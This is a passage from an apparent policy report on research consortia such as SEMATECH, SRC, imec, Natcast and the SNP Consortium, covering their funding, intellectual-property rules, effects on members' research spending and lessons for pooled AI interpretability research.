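SEMATECH originally planned to spend over 80 percent of its budget internally, mostly on building and running an experimental chip factory. The factory would work on chips with features 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, then 0.5, then 0.35. IBM and AT&T contributed chip designs and manufacturing processes, and SEMATECH met the first target in 1989. But private companies had been selling chips with features that small since 1986, according to Reason. Rodgers argued that the factory could not teach anyone how to make chips cheaply, because companies cut costs by producing in large volumes for sale.

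In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH's leaders feared that American suppliers would not survive at that level, so they moved money from manufacturing processes to equipment. Payments to equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991, according to Irwin and Klenow. GAO gave a somewhat lower figure for outside research, 48 percent of the 1991 budget, and reported that SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. GAO thought that if SEMATECH had studied the suppliers properly at the start, it would have directed money to them sooner and might have built a cheaper factory.

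Rivals found it easier to agree on equipment because they all bought it and did not compete to sell it. Each chipmaker had reason to keep its own manufacturing process private because it could give the company lower costs than its rivals. A more reliable machine from a shared supplier helped every buyer, and members could still compete on chip design and on how well they used the machine. Joint testing also spared members from testing the same equipment separately. Many suppliers were too small to pay for all the necessary research themselves.

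Members did share some information about their processes, and several found that they had been guarding similar secrets and struggling with the same faults. SEMATECH developed common methods for testing equipment, so suppliers had less need to customise machines for each buyer. In 1990 members also agreed to tell their main suppliers more about their plans and about equipment failures. Executives at 23 of 26 suppliers told GAO that relations with members had improved since then. SEMATECH's projects had mixed success, and GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that two projects with major American suppliers were behind schedule.

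Evidence from other consortia suggests this change was not limited to chipmaking. Majewski (2004), in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, examined contracts and found that direct competitors were more likely to outsource their joint research. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, counted the patents of firms in Japanese government-sponsored consortia before, during and after they took part. They found better results where research could spill over more among members, and slightly worse results where members competed more closely in their product markets.

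SEMATECH mostly paid for applied research, although the same Japanese evidence favoured basic research. About 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Its members could agree on applied research because the benefits reached them through shared suppliers.

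Some of the money also went back to members. SEMATECH installed new machines in members' factories and let them use the machines free in exchange for testing them. In one project Intel received a $1.5 million machine, $700,000 for installation and $1.2 million for the evaluation, which Reason valued together at 23 percent of Intel's yearly dues. Intel did work in return, but the official figures may still overstate how much members paid on balance.

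### Departures, independence and foreign members

SEMATECH lost some support because of its change of direction. According to Irwin and Klenow, LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed in January 1993. Flamm and Wang date all three exits to 1992. The departing companies complained that SEMATECH had abandoned work on advanced manufacturing processes to give cash to equipment makers. The other eleven members stayed, and in 1992 SEMATECH adopted a new plan to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology.

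The government had not decided how its support should end. Congress had expected to pay for five years, but SEMATECH asked for five more, and GAO found no criteria for stopping. SEMATECH officials suggested that funding could continue until one of the largest members left because it was no longer benefiting enough. DARPA proposed moving the money to individual projects that served military needs. SEMATECH objected that this would shift its work from technology usable in two or three years to research that might take more than a decade to become useful.

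Congress renewed the funding in 1993. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its annual subsidy, and federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996. Members then paid more than they had during the subsidy. Flamm and Wang regard these payments as the only certain evidence about SEMATECH's value, since many members evidently thought it was worth the full price. The payments do not show that members would have founded SEMATECH without public money, because by 1996 they already had a working organisation and years of experience with one another.

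SEMATECH at first admitted only American-owned companies. In 1988 it turned away the American operation of a Japanese chipmaker (NEC according to Flamm and Wang, Hitachi according to Irwin and Klenow). By the mid-1990s the best equipment came from suppliers in many countries, and the American industry had recovered enough for its leaders and the Defense Department to accept foreign partners. SEMATECH began a joint project on larger wafers with foreign companies in 1995, created a separate international body in 1998 and merged into it a year later. The new consortium, International SEMATECH, had eight American and five foreign members.

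SEMATECH dropped "International" from its name in 2004 and placed some of its manufacturing projects in a subsidiary. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) listed nine full members, including Samsung and Intel, and six companies that had joined only the subsidiary and could not see the most advanced research. By then SEMATECH was receiving public money again, this time from Texas and New York rather than the Pentagon. The two states subsidised the sites within their borders because they wanted local industry.

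### The shared technology roadmap

SEMATECH's most unusual work was a shared timetable for the whole industry. A new generation of chips needs improvements in many areas at once, including lithography (printing circuit patterns with light), materials and measurement. A supplier that finishes its part early may have no customers until the other parts are ready. Chipmakers and suppliers therefore worked out which technologies the next generation would need, when each had to be ready and which unsolved problems could delay the rest.

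A federal advisory council started this process with a workshop, and SEMATECH then took the technical lead. The first official roadmap, in 1994, assumed that a new chip generation would arrive about every three years, as in the past. The next one arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap planned for two-year intervals. Industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later helped make the roadmap international.

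For a given level of performance, microprocessor prices fell by about 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and, after the change, by about 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm estimated that cheaper manufacturing accounted for roughly half of the decline in the late 1990s, and that the faster timetable accounted for between a sixth and a third of that half, which would be about 8 to 17 percent of the total decline. The roadmap accounts for only part of that share, because stronger competition also gave companies a reason to move faster. Flamm was not a detached observer, because he had helped to devise the policy of admitting foreign firms while he was a government official.

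Some people in the industry later called for a return to three-year intervals between generations because each one was so expensive, but no firm wanted to wait while its rivals went ahead. A shared plan could speed up research without giving the firms a way to agree on a slower pace.

### What members and outsiders gained

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated what members earned on their investment in a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. They asked member companies what each project had been worth and calculated an internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the benefits would just repay the costs. Members had never tracked these benefits consistently, so the answers were partly guesswork. When a company would not give a number, the researchers counted its benefit as zero, so they thought their rates of return were probably too low. But Flamm and Wang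 point out that the companies that did answer may have guessed too high or too low. The study also left out benefits to the rest of society.

Other estimates came from interested parties. According to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite, Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, for about $17 million a year. SEMATECH later claimed to give members a 540 percent annual return. One of its strategists presented that figure at a conference, and Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* repeated it. These figures show that members and managers were pleased, but they are a poor basis for estimating another consortium's value.

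In a 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, John Horrigan studied companies' share prices instead of asking the companies. He used event studies, which test whether a company's shares move unusually when news appears, to measure reactions to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares gained strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, while they gained little for members that mainly sold chips, including Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD.

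One possible reason is that competition forced chip sellers to pass their savings on to customers, while companies that used their own chips kept more of the benefit. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members' share prices rose, which Flamm and Wang take as a sign of sizeable spillovers. The ten outside chipmakers GAO interviewed generally reported slight benefits at most. Both findings could be right, since investors may have expected gains that had not yet arrived, but neither is strong enough to support an estimate of how much outsiders gained.

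### What happened to members' own research

Joint research might raise or lower members' total research spending. Irwin and Klenow tested this with financial data on 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993. They measured each firm's research spending, including any SEMATECH dues, as a percentage of sales. Members' average rose from 10.5 percent before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

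That comparison could mislead, because many of the non-members were new companies and young firms often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. The economists therefore estimated an equation of this form:

research intensity = firm effect + year effect + age effect + ρ × last year's intensity + σ × membership

Membership equals 1 in years when a firm belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so σ measures how much membership changed research intensity. The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole industry. Irwin and Klenow reported that membership cut research intensity by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. They took 1.4 points as typical, applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, and calculated a reduction of about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the research spending of all firms in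 the sample.

Irwin and Klenow's sample contained only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members, because it was limited to firms whose main business was semiconductors. It left out IBM, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and the other members that gained most in Horrigan's study. Irwin and Klenow also surveyed all fourteen past and present members, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

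When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with the original data, they found serious errors in the published table. It had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and one of the sales estimates had a misplaced decimal point. The effect of membership was −0.01 percentage points, instead of −1.04, when every firm counted equally, but it was still −1.53 when firms with more assets counted for more. Applied to the same 1991 sales, the first estimate implies a cut in research spending of about $2 million a year and the second about $317 million.

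Flamm and Wang then removed 12 of the 71 firms because they were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors, and another 11 because they made only simple components such as single transistors. They also added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The table gives their estimates of the immediate effect of membership, in percentage points of sales.

| Firms compared | Data up to | All firms count equally | Larger firms count for more |
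|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms, errors corrected | 1993 | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Chipmakers with a broad range of products | 1993 | −0.21 | −1.29 |
| Broad and specialised chipmakers | 1993 | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| Broad chipmakers, larger sample | 1998 | +1.24 | −2.28 |
| Broad, specialised and design-only firms, larger sample | 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

The effect in later years can be larger, because each year's budget partly depends on the previous year's. In the third row, ρ is 0.34 for the estimate that gives larger firms more weight, so the long-run effect is −1.52 / (1 − 0.34), or about −2.3 percentage points. That result was statistically significant. But when Flamm and Wang used a method better suited to this kind of dependence, the uncertainty became so large that they usually could not tell the effect from zero. Most of their estimates also suggested that suppliers that worked with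 SEMATECH did more research, but the data were consistent with no effect or a reduction.

Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The table supports this conclusion only for larger firms, since the equal-weight estimates range from an increase to an implausibly large cut. The $300 million saving is not an established figure.

### Less duplication or less research

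If members did spend less, they may still have learned as much. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine. If they instead pay for one $10 million test together and share the results, the industry saves $90 million and every company learns just as much. Irwin and Klenow called this the sharing hypothesis and thought it fitted their results best. They argued that the hypothesis gave no reason for a government subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating should be willing to pay for the cooperation themselves.

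They contrasted it with a commitment hypothesis, in which SEMATECH made members spend more on research that also helped their rivals. Firms would be tempted to leave such research to others, so a subsidy could be justified. Members contributed about $100 million a year, so SEMATECH could have raised their total spending by at most that amount.

Lower spending could also mean that members dropped useful projects. In the models of joint research budgets, coordination has this effect when spillovers are low. Public money might also have paid for work that members would otherwise have funded. In either case, a subsidy with no conditions would be hard to defend, because taxpayers would be helping companies cut their own research. A government could require members to maintain their research budgets, but that would also discourage them from cutting duplicate work.

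Flamm and Wang argue that the direction of spending cannot settle the matter, mainly because joint research may make private projects more attractive instead of replacing them. For example, two companies might each need $30 million of preliminary work before spending $20 million on a product of their own that would earn $45 million. Neither would go ahead alone, because the full cost is $50 million. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, each spends $35 million in total, and both projects become profitable. Total research spending rises from zero to $70 million, even though the companies have only shared costs.

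They also point out that a subsidy can be justified even without spillovers, because a company that cannot charge each customer the full value of an invention may invest too little in it. And if sharing makes the industry more profitable, new firms may enter and do their own research. Irwin and Klenow had acknowledged that the analysis becomes harder when joint and private research are not substitutes. The critique is persuasive on this point. Spending totals don't show which projects members stopped, which they started or who benefited, and a government would need to know all of this to decide whether to support a consortium.

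If the sharing hypothesis holds for interpretability, AI developers could spend less in total because they would stop duplicating each other's tools. The funding gap would then grow in dollars, even though the research was no worse. Spending could instead rise, and the gap shrink, if shared tools made more private investigations worthwhile.

### Did SEMATECH revive the industry?

SEMATECH's original mission was to help the American industry regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected SEMATECH to show by then that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment, but this would only bring the United States level with Japan. Japanese factories still had lower costs and produced a higher share of working chips. GAO called the original mission unrealistic on a budget of $200 million a year. In its July progress review, *Federal Research* (1992), GAO noted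 that American chipmakers and suppliers seemed to have stopped their decline.

SEMATECH probably did not cause most of the early recovery, because American chipmakers' profits began to rise in 1988, when SEMATECH was barely operating and its research could not yet have changed much in members' factories. Irwin and Klenow list other explanations, including a large fall in the dollar, a trade agreement that restrained Japanese competition, and growing demand for microprocessors instead of memory chips. They did find that members' profits rose relative to non-members', by about 5 to 7 percentage points of sales, but their estimates for investment and productivity were too uncertain to explain why.

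Reason went further and called SEMATECH at best irrelevant. It credited the recovery to innovative chip design, much of it at young companies outside the consortium, some of which owned no factories. American firms held 48 percent of the market for complex logic chips, against 43 percent for Japanese firms, but only 23 percent of the market for standard memory chips. These figures are good evidence against the early belief that the industry could not survive without DRAMs. They are weaker evidence that SEMATECH did nothing, since Intel, the most successful American microprocessor maker, was a member, and the companies without factories still depended on other firms to make their chips well.

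The case for SEMATECH is stronger in equipment, where suppliers reported better relations with their customers and members adopted common testing methods. Japan's chipmakers, whose VLSI projects had inspired SEMATECH, also thought well enough of SEMATECH to copy it in the mid-1990s. But nobody has estimated how the equipment industry would have fared without SEMATECH, and many of the same changes in trade and exchange rates also helped suppliers.

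## Pooled university research and shared laboratories in semiconductors

SEMATECH's members ran their own research factory and later paid their suppliers to improve equipment. Chipmakers also pool money through the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which pays universities to do research, and at imec, a nonprofit laboratory in Belgium where engineers from rival firms work together. In 2023 the United States began to build a national centre partly inspired by imec, but the government withdrew the money two years later.

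### How SRC's members choose and use university research

The American chipmakers' trade association founded SRC in 1982, five years before SEMATECH. According to the encyclopedia entry *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, SRC brings together more than 25 companies and government agencies and contracts with over 100 universities. LaPedus lists members that compete directly, such as AMD and Intel in processors and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in memory chips.

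SRC's *Research Funding Opportunities* explains that members choose the research topics and SRC then asks researchers for white papers, which are short project outlines. A committee of advisers from member companies and SRC's technical staff invites full proposals for the most promising projects, and a similar committee decides which to fund. Contracts usually run for several years, but the first funding term lasts only 12 months. Members have to tell one another which problems they want solved, but they can keep their own technology private because the work happens at universities.

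The university owns what it invents. SRC receives a worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence and passes it on to all its members, who can then make, use or sell products based on the invention. The university may also license the invention to outside companies, unless SRC uses its option to negotiate an exclusive licence. Outsiders can often get the same technology, but they have no right to it and may have to pay.

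A free licence is of little use if the invention depends on an older patent that members cannot use. Consortia therefore distinguish background rights, which cover what a participant brought to a project, from foreground rights, which cover what the project produced. SRC cannot fund a project unless it first obtains a licence to any background patents and software that members would need, or changes the project to avoid them.

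This rule has drawbacks for universities. MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* warned professors in 2023 that if they failed to declare background rights before signing, SRC and its members would receive a free licence to those rights. Investors in start-ups generally want exclusive rights, so a professor who hoped to found a company could lose a valuable asset. MIT strongly encouraged its faculty to propose projects that needed none of their background rights. That advice protects the university, but it could steer experienced researchers away from the topics they know best.

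Researchers can publish their results, but they must send SRC any paper, poster or slides at least 60 days in advance. SRC can ask for another 30 days to remove confidential information or file a patent. Members therefore see results two or three months before everyone else. That delay would matter more in interpretability, where methods change quickly.

### Graduates as a benefit of membership

Outsiders can read the published papers without paying, so members need another reason to keep contributing. One reason is the supply of trained graduates. SRC's *Semiconductor Research Corporation Releases $26 Million in New Research Funds* lists "highly experienced students" among the benefits of membership, along with research results and patents. Professors must report which students join and leave each project. SRC's *How-Tos for Industry* explains how members can look up these students and join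 a project as a liaison, which can put a company's engineers in touch with students well before they graduate.

A graduate who has spent years on a research problem makes an employer better able to absorb outside research. SRC adds to the number of engineers available, whereas SEMATECH borrowed engineers from its members. SRC has sponsored more than 15,000 students, although that total does not show how many went to work for members or how many would have trained in the field anyway. Non-members can also hire these graduates. Training may be especially useful to fund in interpretability, which has so few researchers.

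SRC's programmes have been fairly cheap. Evertiq's *SRC & DARPA invest $194 million on university R&D projects* reported a five-year commitment to six university centres, or about $39 million a year. The earlier Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which studied alternatives to standard chip technology, began in 2005 with $20 million a year of public and private money. Individual grants are small. Purdue University's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026) announced three years of funding for five projects, an average of $270,000 per project per year.

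There is less evidence about what this money achieved than there is for SEMATECH. A study of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, summarised on the grants database Grantome, suggested that such partnerships could help firms with long-term problems that their own reduced research departments struggled to address. The researchers acknowledged that they had studied only one case. Their study supports the idea that rivals will pay for long-term, basic research if universities do it, but it does not estimate the return.

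### imec's affiliation programmes

imec began work in Leuven in 1984. It now has its own chip-making facilities, thousands of employees and a yearly budget of about a billion dollars, according to Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*. Much of its joint research takes place in affiliation programmes, each of which covers one technical area, such as stacking chips on top of one another.

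A company pays a fee to join an imec programme, and these fees help fund the laboratory. The company's engineers can then work alongside imec's staff. 3D InCites describes imec researchers in the stacked-chip programme working with engineers from chip companies, their main suppliers and universities.

The partners also need permission to use one another's existing intellectual property. Ryckaert and Van den Broeck (2008), in *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model*, explain that imec starts from non-exclusive licences and tries to prevent partners from blocking one another with patents. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the think tank IFP, reports that members do not have to contribute background rights, but those that contribute more receive more rights to the results. A start-up with one valuable patent can therefore join without contributing it, in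 exchange for fewer rights to the results.

Companies continue their private research during a joint project, so the partners must also agree on what falls outside it. imec's *FAQ about Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)*, written for a separate scheme called imec.icon, uses the word "sideground" for knowledge that someone develops during the project but not as part of it.

imec shares early-stage results with all fee-paying members, but shares the results of later, applied research only with the members that worked directly on it. Partners may co-own results or license them to one another. imec rarely reserves a result for one company, because other members' fees helped pay for the work. Its slides also list customised programmes and services, which may suit a company that wants research for its own use.

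Under imec's rules, if two rival chipmakers and a start-up joined a programme on a new transistor material, all three would receive the early measurements of how it behaves. If one chipmaker and the start-up then developed a way to manufacture it, the other chipmaker would keep the measurements but get no access to the manufacturing method. SEMATECH's members had been reluctant to share their manufacturing processes at all. These rules would have let them cooperate on the early work and separate later.

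IFP credits imec with an important role in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns. It also describes a 15-year effort that brought toolmakers and chipmakers together to make gallium nitride transistors on silicon and, by December 2023, had outperformed the industry's alternatives. However, IFP was urging American officials to learn from imec, and it did not estimate what the companies would have achieved without imec.

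### Public money and access to results

imec depended on government money for years before companies paid for most of its work. IFP puts the public share of its income at 90 percent in 1984, 50 percent in 1992, 20 percent in 2004 and 17 percent by 2024. Zhang gives slightly different figures, with full government funding at the start and 75 percent of the budget from industry in 2024. The recent figures are compatible if IFP counted only the Flemish regional government and imec received another 8 percent from elsewhere. Even 17 percent of a billion dollars is $170 million a year, more than the Pentagon's annual contribution to SEMATECH before inflation.

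According to IFP, who funds a consortium should determine how widely it shares results. If members pay for most of the work, they will object to outsiders using it for free, whereas a government can pay for research that everyone may use. IFP's figures for four large laboratories only partly fit this pattern.

| Laboratory | Public share of budget | Access to results |
|---|---|---|
| imec, Belgium | 17% | Early results for all paying members, later results for direct collaborators |
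| ITRI, Taiwan | 65% | Non-exclusive for publicly funded work, exclusive for work a company commissions |
| Leti, France | About two-thirds, including research contracts | Better licence terms for French and European companies |
| AIST, Japan | About 75% | Often public for basic research, joint ownership for work with partners |

AIST gets most of its money from the state and publishes much of its basic research. Leti gets nearly as large a share of its funding from the French state but favors domestic and European companies, because its purpose is to help them. A government's aims can affect who benefits from a laboratory's research as much as the size of its contribution does.

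SEMATECH does not show that wider access destroys a consortium, though members may well dislike free-riding. IFP also used it as a warning, writing that it failed when members stopped paying because it had given up their exclusive licence. But the members that left complained mainly about its change of research direction, and the rest kept paying.

### How the United States created and closed Natcast

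The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for semiconductor research. The law required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) and run it as a consortium with private companies and other agencies. The department decided that an independent nonprofit should operate the centre. It appointed a committee to choose the trustees, who incorporated the nonprofit as SemiUS in October 2023 and later renamed it Natcast.

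Officials wanted Natcast to outlast the government's initial support. Members of the industry committee that advised them expected it to become valuable enough to support itself. IFP recommended a funding schedule modelled on imec's. Public money would pay for the laboratories in the first five years, membership and project fees would cover more of the costs in the next five, and the centre would rely on work for individual companies only after that.

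GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that Natcast had registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned to give paying members access to shared equipment, joint research and training. It had also awarded $825 million for an extreme ultraviolet lithography centre in New York and chosen partners or sites for two other facilities. The Commerce Department had promised Natcast up to $7.4 billion under agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025.

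The last agreement was dated 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office. It made Natcast the centre's operator for ten years, required the department to pay Natcast every year and when it reached certain milestones, and limited the government's power to end the arrangement. These terms were meant to protect long-term research from policy changes. But a person familiar with Natcast told Zhang that the new administration soon delayed Natcast's research awards and building plans by withholding approvals.

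In a letter to Natcast's chief executive on 25 August, commerce secretary Lutnick (2025) declared the agreement void from the start. He argued that the previous administration had broken the law by creating Natcast, so the government owed it nothing. He did not use the agreement's limited grounds for termination. He also complained that former officials held many of Natcast's senior posts and that the agreement would constrain future administrations.

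The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the legal argument a week later in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). That act lets an agency create a corporation to act on its behalf only if a law specifically authorises it. The CHIPS Act called for a public-private consortium but did not mention a new corporation to run it. The Commerce Department had given the trustees a guidebook with ready-made bylaws and incorporation papers, and they had followed it closely. The office concluded that the department had in effect established Natcast itself, even though private individuals signed the papers.

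The opinion is the executive branch's own legal advice, not a court ruling. Zhang reports that the Justice Department had informally told the Biden administration the plan was lawful, and that the opinion called the reasoning behind that advice flawed. Congress could have avoided the problem. In the same act, it explicitly ordered the energy secretary to establish a nonprofit foundation, and it could have done the same for the semiconductor centre.

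Natcast had almost no other income. It laid off its staff and stopped operating in September 2025, less than two years after it was incorporated. GAO found that the government recovered most of the money it had paid out but lost $64.1 million to closing costs, such as leases, and also lost at least two years of planning. The government cancelled the New York award and the preliminary awards for the other projects.

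### The centre since Natcast

The NSTC still exists in law, but it has no working consortium like the one Natcast was building. In April 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new charter under which it will run the centre itself. The charter names the departments of defence and energy and the National Science Foundation as members, but in May Commerce officials told GAO they had not yet engaged with any of them. GAO concluded in August that Commerce lacked a sufficiently detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. Commerce agreed to produce one, and GAO asked for it within a year.

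The Commerce Department has been offering CHIPS Act research money to individual companies, often in return for shares. By July 2026 it had made three such awards, worth $900 million, and nine preliminary ones for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion. It then signed letters of intent for a further $874 million (Jamison, 2026, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*). In November it announced a final award of up to $100 million to Atom Computing, a quantum computing company (NIST, 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*). Funding companies separately does not give rivals a shared laboratory or common results, though the companies may still do valuable research.

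The consortium could be harder to rebuild than it was to start. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years working with Natcast "only to have it go away", and that many would probably choose not to take part again.

imec also began with nearly all its money from government, so early dependence on one public funder does not doom a shared laboratory. But that support lasted long enough for imec to find other income. Half its budget still came from public sources after eight years, whereas Natcast lost its funding seven months after signing its long-term agreement.

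SRC's experience suggests that a sound legal basis might not have saved Natcast. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded SRC, an established organisation that the government had not created, $285 million to run an institute on digital twins, computer models of real manufacturing equipment and processes. More than 100 companies and academic institutions joined. That December the department ended the award "for convenience", a standard contract term that lets the government withdraw without alleging fault. Officials told GAO that the institute did not match the administration's priorities.

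The institute closed in February 2026, and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees. But SRC kept its member companies and university programmes, and by September it was funding universities through a new programme on chips and packaging. LaPedus describes the programme as starting with 21 projects and just over $13 million, less than a twentieth of the cancelled award.

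## The SNP Consortium and research released to prevent patents

Companies that join SRC or imec get advantages over outsiders, such as early access to results or a free licence. In 1999 a group of drug companies and a charity formed the SNP Consortium, which gave its members no such advantage. It released its results to everyone at the same time so that no one could patent them.

The results were single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, which are places where people's DNA differs by one chemical letter. SNPs can help researchers find genes linked to disease or to a patient's response to a drug. Drug companies feared that other firms would patent SNPs in large numbers, and that anyone developing a drug or diagnostic test would first have to negotiate with many patent owners. Merck had already faced a similar threat and dealt with it alone.

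### The Merck Gene Index

In 1991 Craig Venter, a biologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found a fast way to identify genes by reading a short piece of each one, called an expressed sequence tag. NIH applied for patents on 337 of these tags that year and on 2,375 more in 1992, and also claimed the still unknown genes they came from. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how private companies did the same on a larger scale. By early 1994 Human Genome Sciences, which held the commercial rights to Venter's later work, had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences. Its competitor Incyte said it had applied for 40,000 more.

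Some drug companies paid for access. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham signed a $125 million deal for exclusive use of Human Genome Sciences' tags. Merck instead announced an initial $10 million in September 1994 for Washington University in St. Louis and other groups to produce tags and release them free in public databases. *Merck Gene Index Update* (Human Genome News, 1996) reports that the project had submitted more than 245,000 tags. The project had published over 800,000 by 1998, according to *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (Merges, 2004).

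Merck's motive was commercial, since it sold drugs and needed gene sequences to develop them. A company cannot patent a sequence that someone else published before the company found it, so each new tag in a public database was one that Merck would not have to license. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, suggested that Merck may also have wanted university scientists to use the data for basic research at public expense, which could lead to new drugs sooner. At least two private firms were already well ahead of Merck in collecting tags, so it had little to lose by making them free. Eisenberg observed that the companies praising the public domain were often the ones behind in such races.

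Merck went ahead with the index even though it knew competitors would use it without paying, much as the largest country in an alliance may pay for defence that its allies also enjoy. Alan Williamson, the Merck executive who designed the index, argued that research tools were generally "pre-competitive" for drug companies. But the index may not have given Merck all the protection it wanted. A tag covers only part of a gene, and by 2000 Eisenberg thought that publishing tags was unlikely to prevent patents on whole genes.

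### Members and money

In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French company, to build private SNP databases and patent the markers that looked valuable. A group including Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly preparing something similar. Two months later Williamson led a discussion at the council that advised the US government on the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA. According to Sturdy, the council decided to create a public collection of SNPs, and the head of the American genome institute suggested a consortium of public and private funders.

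Drug companies also wanted to save money. Morgan (2003), in *New Paradigms in Industry*, recalled that Glaxo had expected to spend about $250 million on a first map of 150,000 SNPs, and that every company would have needed its own. Morgan worked for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and helped run the consortium.

The SNP Consortium began in April 1999 as a nonprofit company. Its ten founding drug companies were AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. Under the plan that the SNP Consortium (1999) presented to NIH that July, each company would pay $2 million in the first year and $1 million in the second. The Wellcome Trust would add $14 million, for a total of $44 million. Finding SNPs would cost $31.5 million, mapping them $6.9 million, and administration and outside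 advisers less than $3 million.

Every company paid the same amount, whereas SEMATECH's members had paid according to their sales. A flat fee was practical because the founders were all large companies and $3 million was a small sum for them. Members could withdraw only if the project underperformed. The board needed two-thirds of its members present to make decisions, which it made by majority vote. The committees below it worked by consensus.

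IBM, Motorola and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech had joined by July 2000. If each of them also paid $3 million, total contributions came to $53 million, which is consistent with the "more than $50 million" in *Openness as infrastructure* (Wilbanks, 2011). Merck was not on the 1999 or 2000 member lists, even though Williamson had helped start the discussions. Merck could still use the map for free.

### How the centres divided the work

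Three genome centres, the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, Washington University and the Sanger Centre in England, were each to find 100,000 SNPs. They took pooled DNA from 24 people of diverse ancestry, read the same segments several times and looked for positions where the letters differed. In a pilot study they found about 8,000 candidates, with an initial error rate of about 15 percent. Better software cut this to 5 percent, which met the project's standard.

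A SNP is much more useful if researchers know where it lies in the genome. Stanford was to locate about 36,000 SNPs in the laboratory, at roughly $193 each. Computers would locate the rest by matching them to the sequence that the Human Genome Project was publishing. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York ran the database.

The contracts set quarterly targets. Each of the three search centres had to find 1,333 SNPs in the first quarter of full work and 17,750 in the last. If a centre fell behind, the consortium could end its contract or give its work to another centre. The members therefore did not have to trust the centres' own descriptions of their progress.

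The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs and map at least 150,000 of them by April 2001. By July 2000 the centres had found over 140,000 and mapped 102,719, according to *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000), a release from the American genome institute, NHGRI. A month later, BioCentury's *SNP Consortium releases data set* (2000) reported that the consortium had published 296,990. Wilbanks puts the number at 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually 1.8 million, six times the original goal.

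The Human Genome Project deserves much of the credit because it produced sequence data faster than expected. The centres could compare new DNA fragments with that sequence to find and place SNPs more quickly. *A map of human genome sequence variation*, published in 2001 by the International SNP Map Working Group, describes 1.42 million SNPs, which came mainly from the consortium and the Human Genome Project's data.

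Morgan compared the consortium's $44 million with Glaxo's $250 million and called the project "spectacularly successful". The comparison exaggerates what the companies gained from pooling, because a company working alone could also have used the public sequence and the cheaper methods. It is fairer to compare the $3 million each member paid with the $44 million one company would have had to pay to carry out the consortium's plan alone. A charity paid $14 million of the remaining $41 million, and the other nine companies paid the rest.

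### Filing for patents nobody would own

Patent examiners reject a claim if the invention was already known, and lawyers call that earlier knowledge prior art. The simplest way to create prior art is to publish. IBM had done this since 1958 in a bulletin of inventions it chose not to patent. The SNP Consortium used a slower method that gave its prior art an earlier date.

1. The consortium's lawyers put newly found SNPs into bundles and filed a provisional patent application for each bundle, at first every quarter and later every month. A provisional application is a placeholder that fixes a filing date.
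2. They followed it with a full application, while the scientists worked out where the SNPs lay.
3. Once a SNP had a place on the map, they converted the application into a statutory invention registration. The US Patent Office publishes such a registration without judging whether the invention deserves a patent, and the applicant gives up the right to one.
4. The consortium released the mapped SNPs on its website and in a public database.

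The consortium thus gave up its own patent claims but kept the early filing date. Suppose it filed an application for a SNP in February, a rival found the same SNP in March, and the consortium released it in May. Under American law the registration counted from February, so the rival could not patent the SNP. If the consortium had published in May without filing, the rival might have obtained the patent.

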